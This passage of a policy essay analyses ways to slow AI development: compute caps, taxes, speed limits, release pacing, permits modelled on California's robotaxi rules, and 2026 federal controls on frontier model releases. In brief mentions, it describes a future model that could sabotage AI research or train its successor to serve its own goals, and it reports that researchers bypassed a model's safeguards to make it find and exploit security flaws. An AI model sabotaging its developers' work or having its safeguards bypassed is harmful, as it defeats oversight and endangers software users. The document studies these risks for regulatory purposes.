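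*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a permit system for the computing that companies use to run AI. Its main aims are to reward efficiency, reduce emissions and help universities and small companies, which could profit by selling permits they don't need. A cap on operations suits those aims, but rewarding efficiency can weaken the cap's protection against accidents, because a company that halves the computing per task can run twice as many tasks on the same permits.

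Tradable permits work well when the harm is the same whoever causes it, as with carbon dioxide emissions. They work less well for AI training, because one lab could buy every other company's allowance and train a much larger model than any of them could have trained alone. The danger that Aguirre wants to prevent depends on the size of the largest run, so a training cap would need to stay fixed for each model, with no trading. Permits would suit ordinary agent tasks better, though a permit per operation would track risk as poorly as a token tax.

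### Less compute for the same ability

The main weakness of compute caps is that developers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table applies that rate to a training cap of $10^{27}$ operations.

| Years after the cap | What the same cap buys, in first-year operations | Cap that would hold ability constant |
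|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{27}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| 1 | $6 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 2 | $3.6 \times 10^{28}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3 | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and outside estimates of their training compute were typically too high. The training cap that Aguirre proposed in March 2025 is $10^{27}$ operations, so it would not have stopped any of those models. They also fall below the threshold in SB 53, California's existing transparency law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

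A cap on the computing used to run AI also weakens as tasks need fewer operations. If the operations needed for a task of the same quality fell by two-thirds each year, a fixed cap would allow three times as many tasks after one year and nine times as many after two. Companies can also get around a training cap by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by having a model reason for longer when it runs, which moves computing from training to use.

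Fixed legal thresholds have a related problem because they can become too low for some models and too high for others. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass this figure, which dates from 2023. Experts and national governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. As companies buy more chips, a fixed threshold covers more models, many of them ordinary, while better algorithms can allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute and stay below it. Raising the threshold deals with the first problem but makes the second worse.

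The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let a new Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending so that they reach the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's section-by-section summary (2026). The bill does not provide for lowering them. Counting revenue and spending helps because a lab that uses compute more efficiently may still have high revenue or spending. But if a small company could build a dangerous model in 2029 with the compute that an ordinary model took in 2026, raising the thresholds would not help.

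### Moving the cap

Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, holding ability constant would mean cutting the cap by about 36% every quarter. California's emergency services office could do this at quarterly reviews, but companies would lobby hard against each cut because it would leave them with chips they had paid for and could not use for their most valuable work. They might also rush to train models just before each cut, which would bring releases forward.

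A schedule written into law would be harder to lobby against, but errors in it would compound. Suppose the law assumed sixfold progress each year. After two years, the cap would be four times too tight if the true rate was threefold, and four times too loose if it was twelvefold. A cap also becomes harder to enforce as it falls. If it fell sixfold a year from $10^{27}$, it would reach $10^{25}$ after about 31 months. A training run of that size needs roughly 2,000 H100 chips for five months, so the regulator would have to watch many companies instead of a few.

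Better algorithms erode a cap on the final training run. Limiting research computing handles this problem better, because companies discover those algorithms partly by running experiments, so a cap on experiments would slow their progress. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have mattered more than training compute in recent models. The share limits in the California bill and in Larsen and Dean's proposal therefore have an advantage over Aguirre's training cap. But they can't stop ideas from reaching companies through published papers or labs outside the five, and they would be weaker if AI systems wasted fewer experiments.

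Even a leaky cap can be worth having if its supporters want to delay AI. At sixfold progress a year, capping training compute at a tenth of what labs would otherwise use delays a given ability by about 15 months. A tax that doubled the price of AI would delay its spread by about three months at the rate of price decline described earlier. Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate is similar to the 15-month figure, though it concerns a different limit.

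Regulators could instead tie the cap to what models can do, tightening it when tests show that a given amount of computing now produces a more dangerous system. This would account for better algorithms without requiring regulators to forecast them. But the tests would have to be hard to game, and because they would take place after training, the cap would tighten only after a more dangerous system had been built. This approach would also lose much of the simplicity that makes counting chips attractive.

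## Limits on the speed of release

A cap on compute slows new models only indirectly, and better algorithms weaken the cap every year. A rule can instead limit speed directly, by setting how long a developer must wait before deploying a stronger model or how many people may use it in its first year. People in the industry call this pacing.

In Shavell's model, a million agent tasks do the same expected harm whether they run over a week or a year, because everyone already knows the risk of each task. Speed matters when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is and people cannot easily give it up once they find out. A slow release then leaves time to discover the danger while few people depend on the technology.

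### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, even if use of the technology doesn't grow, for example when laboratory researchers find a flaw. Learning by doing comes from using the technology more widely.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new AI service to 10 million people for five years, and there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw. For every million users, a sound service does $100 million of net good a year, and a flawed one does $300 million of net harm. The expected net benefit is therefore $20 million a year per million users. A flaw would become apparent within one year. The table gives the expected net benefit of three plans, in millions of dollars. The first two columns assume that people who start using the service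 cannot stop.

| Plan | Time alone reveals the flaw | Only use reveals the flaw | Only use reveals it, but users can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| Wait a year, then release to everyone unless a flaw has appeared | 3,200 | 800 | 2,600 |
| Release to 1 million people now, and to the rest after a year unless a flaw has appeared | 2,980 | 2,980 | 3,220 |

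Each plan is best in one column. Waiting is best if time alone reveals the flaw, and releasing to everyone is best if people can stop using the service. The small first release is never much worse than the best plan, which makes it attractive to a regulator that doesn't know which column applies.

AI probably falls between the second and third columns. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, although customers who have rebuilt their businesses around it will object. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) suggests that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

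### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which it does lasting damage in every sector that uses it. Sectors then switch back to the old technology if they can, but some cannot. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

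Let $\mu$ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, and $\lambda$ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Each year without one is good news, so the probability falls:

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

If it starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 5%, it drops to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. In the simplest case, a sector should switch once

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

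Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates, $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future, $\eta$ is the chance of being stuck, and $\delta$ is the damage as a multiple of output. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster comes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

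In an example by Acemoglu and Lensman, an old and a new technology start out equally good, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. After a disaster, half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

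| Year in which the new technology should reach | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| The first sector | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| Every sector | 43 | 59 |

The technology that brings faster growth should start earlier but spread more slowly. It should spread more slowly because, in the last term of the formula, a dollar of yearly damage that grows by 2.6% a year counts as $71 today, while one that grows by 3.8% counts as $500. The benefits of faster growth are larger too, but a year's delay loses only one year of them, while a disaster that traps a sector does permanent damage.

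These dates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. At a discount rate of 5%, the $500 would fall to $83. The late start also comes from assuming that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so nobody loses much by ignoring it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the fact that more than a billion people already choose to use AI.

A deeper problem is that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the disaster simply as time passes, however few sectors use the technology, as in the first column of the earlier table. The economist Joshua Gans, in a 2025 article on how learning about harms affects the best rate of AI adoption, assumed instead that society learns from use. Delay then postpones the learning as well as the harm, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman treat their assumption as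 a simplification, and mention that later work could study trying the technology in a few sectors first.

Their case against a single tax doesn't depend on how society learns. Firms count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt too early. The tax that corrects this is

$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

where $\gamma$ is the part of the damage that the firm counts. If firms ignored damage equal to their whole yearly output, the tax at the start of the example would be 36% of output with the slower technology and 250% with the faster one.

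The right tax differs between sectors, and a uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Suppose a disaster in social media would do damage worth four times the sector's output, of which the platforms would bear 1.5 times output. A disaster in manufacturing would do damage worth twice output, and the manufacturers would bear all of it. Manufacturing should adopt the technology first, but under any uniform tax social media does, because its firms have less to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most damage, and letting the others choose when to adopt it. They find that such a ban generally works best combined with a tax.

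### A speed limit with no tax below it

A regulator that sets taxes or dates also has to worry about what developers know and won't tell it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) addresses this problem with a hard limit on development and no tax below it. Their 2026 paper allows for both kinds of learning and arrives at an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps how far the technology may go, charges nothing below the cap, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. In the service example, the cap might be 1 million users in the first year and 10 million in the second if no flaw has appeared.

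A tax below the cap could correct for the harm that developers ignore, but the regulator would need to know a developer's finances to set it. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year per million users from a sound service and loses $10 million from a flawed one. Society would want it to hold back if the chance of a flaw were above 25%, but it does so only above 80%. A tax of $27.5 million per million users would lower the developer's threshold to 25%. But if the developer actually earned $30 million, the same tax would make it hold back at a 6% chance of a flaw and abandon many worthwhile releases. With no tax, the developer holds back only when society would also want it to.

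Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that the adaptive limit gives the best possible guarantee. If the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, society does at least as well as it would under the regulator's control, whatever the developer learns. No policy can guarantee more, because the developer may know only what the regulator knows, and then no policy can beat the regulator's own choice. If the developer has worse news than the regulator, it may stop short of the cap, and society gains.

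Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem is that no policy with this guarantee, other than a plain limit, holds up over time. If a regulator promised taxes or subsidies below the cap, it would later find a change that served society better, so developers could expect it to break its promise. Under a plain limit, only the evidence is left to dispute. This is an advantage when companies lobby against every revision, though the theorem is proved only for a technology with a finite number of levels.

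The guarantee covers developers whose share of the gains is at least as large as their share of the losses. Full strict liability could break this condition. If the developer in the example earned $40 million from a sound service but paid all $300 million of the net harm from a flawed one, it would not release the service whenever the chance of a flaw was above 12%. Some of the releases it gave up would be worth making, but a speed limit cannot make a developer release anything.

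The model also assumes that deployment is never reversed. This assumption makes a careful first year so valuable, and it fits published weights better than a hosted chatbot. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also say that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

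### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Waiting also gives researchers time to make a technology safer, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much safety that time would buy. The paper models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A developer divides its computing between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI is

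$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best model and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, $h(F)$, is the risk of having a model of that capability in operation, which adds up month by month. The second is the risk of stepping up to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the step and not on how fast the developer takes it. Slowing down therefore adds to the first kind of risk and leaves the second unchanged. It helps only if safety research raises $S$ in the meantime.

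Gan then supposes that a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 5%. It also promises that no model will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, so the developer has at most 30. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk from operation alone would be about 57 times the ceiling. If the developer put all its computing into safety research, reducing that risk to the ceiling would take 17.2 months. It could still meet the deadline if safety research were only 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30). If research were less productive than that, no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

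Above 0.57, Gan considers a policy of learning first. The developer does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of its computing instead of half, and the rest can go to safety or to customers.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research needed to keep both promises | Risk of catastrophe, if research is as productive as assumed | Customer services lost over five years |
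|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide the spare computing | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for a year, then keep the usual share for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

The second policy still holds the risk to 8% if safety research turns out to be only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. If its productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan cannot determine whether any policy would work. The 13% loss also understates the harm, because customers would get no service until the 30 months were over, and a developer that depends on sales could hardly survive that without government money.

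The inputs are judgments, as Gan says. The 18 months, the 75%, the 12-month lead and the 40% risk under regulation all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan uses the 40% to infer how productive safety research is, assuming that the regulation works like a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured that productivity. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, and the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. The results also depend on early safety research still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge were lost along the way, learning first would require more productive research than Gan assumes.

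### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four rules that the American government could impose, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to run. Gan tested versions of all four under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, allowing each rule about a year of delay. The last column shows the change in the probability of catastrophe.

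| Rule | Example | What auditors must check | Change in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing serves outside customers | That none of it trains or improves models | 21 to 68 lower, if the freed computing goes to safety research instead |
| Minimum shares of computing | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its work | 15 to 71 lower |
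| Lag on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training nine months ago | Which model does the research | From 36 lower to 12 higher |
| Ceiling on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | From 74 lower to 24 higher |

The minimum shares reduce risk in every version because they move computing into safety research early. The forecasters would make companies publish that research, so that any company using it to build stronger models would also give the results to its competitors. They admit that this could discourage companies from testing safety methods on their latest systems.

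A lag can raise the risk of catastrophe because it slows development most near the end, when the models in operation are already dangerous. If safety research produced nothing, the lag would add 16.8 percentage points to that risk, and the minimum shares would add 5.4. The forecasters think the lag would also postpone the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own goals, an advantage that Gan's model leaves out.

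The forecasters think a ceiling on risk is the best rule if governments run it well, because it rewards a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. But assessors would have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, while companies press them for a lower figure. A government could also abuse the rule to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule based on the number of chips. Even the 1% ceiling is, as the forecasters say, enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

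These rules do little to slow the spread of a finished model. The first two shift computing power towards customers, so people would use existing models more. The lag would probably give the public a new model before the company's own AI researchers. The forecasters count this as a benefit because society would have more time to react, but it would also expose the public earlier to any faults in the model.

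### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delays

Amodei argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) because risk prevention needs time to keep up with what models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one.

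Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

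How much a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would speed it up, because the company keeps using the old model in the meantime. A 60-day wait sets the company back 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, but only 10 if it would add a fifth. The rule therefore has little effect while new models speed up research only slightly, and more as AI does more of the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, which suggests that AI has begun to take over the research.

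Several forecasters think the delays are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waits into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that the 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The delay in training probably slows progress less than its length suggests, because smaller experiments continue in the meantime and Anthropic can use their results when the run starts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near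 the Grand Canyon and says the car needs to stop.

These estimates come from models as uncertain as Gan's, but the waits are short however they are calculated. If reaching dangerous capabilities took six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. The waits may be most useful now as practice, because a company that has never held back a finished model doesn't know how to do it, and neither do its auditors.

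### Rivals

A company that delays a release alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose a two-month delay lowers the expected harm to strangers by $1 billion, of which the developer would have had to pay 5%, or $50 million. The delay also costs users $200 million in late benefits, so its net value to society is $800 million. But if the developer would lose $500 million in profit to a rival in those two months, it won't wait. If a rule made both companies wait, neither would lose customers to the other, and each might lose only $40 million from selling later. Both would then gain from the rule, because each would save $50 million in expected payments for harm.

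*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes the competitive pressure on companies and countries. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. A national law can solve the problem among American companies but not between the United States and China. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

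The AI Futures Project replies that America could delay somewhat without losing its lead. It puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China came too close, American companies could speed up again. Racing might not preserve the lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. A stolen model would give China the same abilities almost at once, so using a slowdown to improve security could widen the lead.

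This is a good argument for slowing down by several months, but a much weaker one for several years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any country's lead. The group therefore wants AI research paused now, as a signal to China, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. The idea that a temporary pause would persuade China to negotiate is a guess, and the months it used up would not be available later, when the models were more dangerous.

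### Late benefits

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that a disease killed his father only a few years before researchers found a cure. For some products the harm is easy to estimate. Waymo estimated that its robotaxis were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, so holding back a fleet of that size for six months would have led to about 23 more such crashes, if every driverless mile replaced a human-driven one.

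This objection is strongest where harm shows up quickly and the company can undo the release, as it can with a software update for cars. In those cases, a small first release provides most of the evidence, and waiting adds little. The objection is weaker for a model that could do permanent damage. Pacing rules also leave existing models in use, and most of these rules free computing for customers, so people lose the improvement but keep the service. Gan's policy of learning first is the exception, because it stops the service as well.

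### Antitrust law

American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of its clearest violations. Anthropic can legally delay its own model, but agreeing with OpenAI that both will delay would be far riskier. The AI Futures Project thinks that coordination between companies might be enough for some of its proposals, and it lists representatives of rival companies among the possible auditors. Both ideas would require competitors to discuss their plans.

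The law has a good economic reason to be suspicious of companies that set their own speed limit. In the agent market, a cartel of careful firms under a negligence rule would maximize its profit by selling only 4.5 million tasks, at $5.50 each. Competing firms would sell 9 million, and net benefit is highest at 7 million. The cartel would do less harm to strangers than competing firms, but the net benefit would be $21.4 million, compared with $22.5 million under competition. Companies that set their own release delay would have the same incentive to choose the most profitable one.

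Lawmakers can avoid this by setting the delay themselves. Amodei's law would do so, and the California bill would partly do so by letting a state office delay the internal use of new models. Companies could then follow the same rule without making an agreement with each other. They would still lobby over the length of the delay, and the leading company might welcome a long one if the rule also held back the companies behind it.

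## Licences and permits that limit scale

A speed limit set by law applies to every developer, but a permit applies to one company's product, so a regulator can base the permit's terms on what that product has done so far. But many permits don't limit how much people use a risky machine. A driving licence, for example, shows that its holder can drive and allows any number of miles. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi medallions does limit how many cabs are on the street.

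A licence that certifies an AI model once, after tests, controls care, as a driving licence does. In the agent market, a regulator could refuse to license any firm that didn't spend $1 a task on precautions. Every firm would comply, charge $1 and sell 9 million tasks, as under a negligence rule, though the right number is 7 million. A scale permit sets how many copies of a system may run, where, and with how much freedom. The regulator could start the firms at 2 million tasks and raise the limit as it learned how often tasks go wrong. It could also let agents make payments without approval only below a certain size, which would limit their autonomy in a way a cap on compute can't.

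### How California licenses robotaxis

Robotaxis are the fullest working example of a scale permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for them in April 2026, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company moves through three stages:

1. It tests its cars with a safety driver at the wheel.
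2. It tests them with nobody at the wheel.
3. It offers them to the public.

In California, self-driving cars must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks 500,000. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe. To carry passengers, they also need a permit from the state's utilities commission. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, explains that this permit builds on the one from the Department of Motor Vehicles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, but only six with a permit to test without one.

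Each permit covers particular conditions, such as certain roads, areas and hours. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires new approval for changes that include driving on a new type of road, in a new area or at different hours, raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, and moving to a different level of automation. A company that wants to expand must update its safety case and, for ordinary cars, test for another 25,000 miles. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News Los Angeles' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

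A permit from California's DMV limits in advance where and when a company's self-driving cars can drive and how autonomous they are, but not how many the company runs. Once the DMV has approved a model of car, its rules let the company run ten times as many without applying again. The DMV limits volume only after something goes wrong, when it can cut the daily fleet, the area or the hours, or require a person on board. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the company agreed at the DMV's request to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise later lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

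### What a small trial can show

A 50,000-mile trial is too short to measure crash risk well. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would be expected to have about 0.19 such crashes over that distance. A system with ten times that crash rate would still have a 15% chance of finishing the trial without one. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

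The number of accidents in a trial varies by chance by roughly its square root, so a regulator needs to see about 100 accidents to measure their rate to within about 10%. If accidents happen at a rate of $r$ per use, that takes about $100/r$ uses.

| Event | Rate | Use needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends a mistaken payment | 1 in 500 payments | 50,000 payments |
| A car has an injury crash, at the human rate | 3.77 per million miles | 27 million miles |
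| An agent causes a disaster | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 billion tasks |

A limited release can measure common mistakes within days, but measuring rare disasters would take so much use that the release would hardly be limited. A tighter limit also means the regulator learns more slowly. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that the companies testing in the state drove just over 9 million miles between them in the year to November 2025. Even that combined total is too small to measure injury crashes precisely.

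The DMV deals with this partly by monitoring cars after it has let them onto the road. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies explain which standards they used. Every quarter they report the miles each car drove and the times a driverless car got stuck. They also submit crash reports and must forward police notices of traffic violations within 72 hours. The DMV therefore sees how much the cars are driven and many of the things that go wrong, which a court hearing one victim's case normally would not.

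### The freeway bar

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The company stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Freeway rides restarted on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

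On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covered Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes.

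Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market that had them, although the DMV has no authority outside California. These markets were five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on city streets continued. Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably handle work zones and emergency vehicles, and it has given no date for lifting the order.

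The freeway bar mainly limits autonomy, since Waymo's cars may still use freeways with a person in control. It also somewhat reduces the number of trips, because passengers value a slower trip on city streets less. Some passengers will instead take the freeway in a car driven by a person. Nobody can yet say whether that is safer, and Waymo's own crash comparison leaves out freeways.

Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, so nobody had a loss to sue over, and even strict liability would have cost the company nothing. The DMV still acted six days later. A tax or a cap also works before anyone is hurt, but it treats a company whose cars drive into work zones the same as one whose cars don't.

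The episode also shows how a permit can fail. The fixes made after May lasted about 14 weeks before the cars were back in a work zone. A regulator that can restrict a product quickly still needs a good test for when to lift the restriction.

### A federal limit on numbers

Federal law limits the number of some driverless cars, but for a reason that has little to do with how safely they drive. American safety standards were written for cars with drivers, so a manufacturer needs an exemption to sell or operate a car without a steering wheel or pedals. At the start of 2026, the law capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported in July that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car.

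The cap on exempt vehicles limits volume directly, but only for some designs. A robotaxi with a steering wheel needs no exemption, so Waymo could deploy the 3,871 vehicles it recalled. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, would need a second year's allowance to build as many, even if its cars crashed less often.

The cap could also stop applying to driverless cars without regulators deciding that larger fleets are safe. In Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026), the head of the federal auto safety regulator said it would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering-wheel requirement. The Transportation Department has also proposed ending the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that met the revised standards would need no exemption,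 so the cap would not apply to it.

### Controlling the release of frontier models

No American agency issues permits like California's for AI models, but in 2026 the federal government controlled several releases anyway. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Early access is a form of care because it allows more testing. It delays a release only if the company would otherwise have been ready sooner. Thirty days would also not be enough to find the fault in the earlier example, which took ten weeks to find.

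The government also used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models were available again on 1 July.

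For 19 days the controls cut use of those two models to zero, although the fault was in the safeguards. A regulator with California's powers could have asked Anthropic to block security work, or to serve only customers it had checked, until it fixed the safeguards. Export controls were designed to separate Americans from foreigners, but nationality had little to do with the danger, since an American criminal could use the same trick.

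Lawfare reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. This is closer to a scale permit because it restricted the number of users at first. The limit's usefulness depended on what the government could learn from those users, and on whether the government had decided beforehand what result would justify a wider release.

Anthropic chose to limit the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April, it gave the model only to selected partners, who use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The same ability would help attackers, so each flaw the partners repair first makes a wider release less dangerous. But this head start helps only if repairs keep pace with discoveries. If partners find 1,000 flaws a month and repair 300, the number of known, unrepaired flaws grows by 700 a month, and an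 attacker who later gets a similar model can find those flaws too.

| Measure | Volume | Autonomy | Release speed | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's freeway bar | Fewer driverless miles | Requires a person in control on freeways | Delays the return of driverless freeway service | Requires proof that the cars recognise work zones |
| Early government access | No limit | No limit | A delay of up to 30 days, if the company waits | More testing |
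| Export controls on Anthropic | No use of two models for 19 days | No limit | Interrupted a release already made | Responded to weak safeguards |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Fewer users at first | No limit | Delayed general release | Time to correct faults |
| Project Glasswing | Selected partners only | No limit | Delayed general release | Partners vetted, flaws repaired |

None of the four AI measures limited what an agent may do without approval. A permit could set such limits in stages, as California does with drivers. Agents might need approval for every payment at first, then only for payments above $50, and the limit could rise as the error rate became clear. Aguirre would set stricter permission requirements for systems that are more autonomous, general and intelligent.

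Lawfare calls the federal arrangements a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its best models has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes another voluntary agreement, between the White House and leading AI companies, as a step towards self-regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security an explicit power to order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Roll Call reports that a company defying an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

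### Use inside the company

Permits for public release do not cover what a company does with a model before release. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

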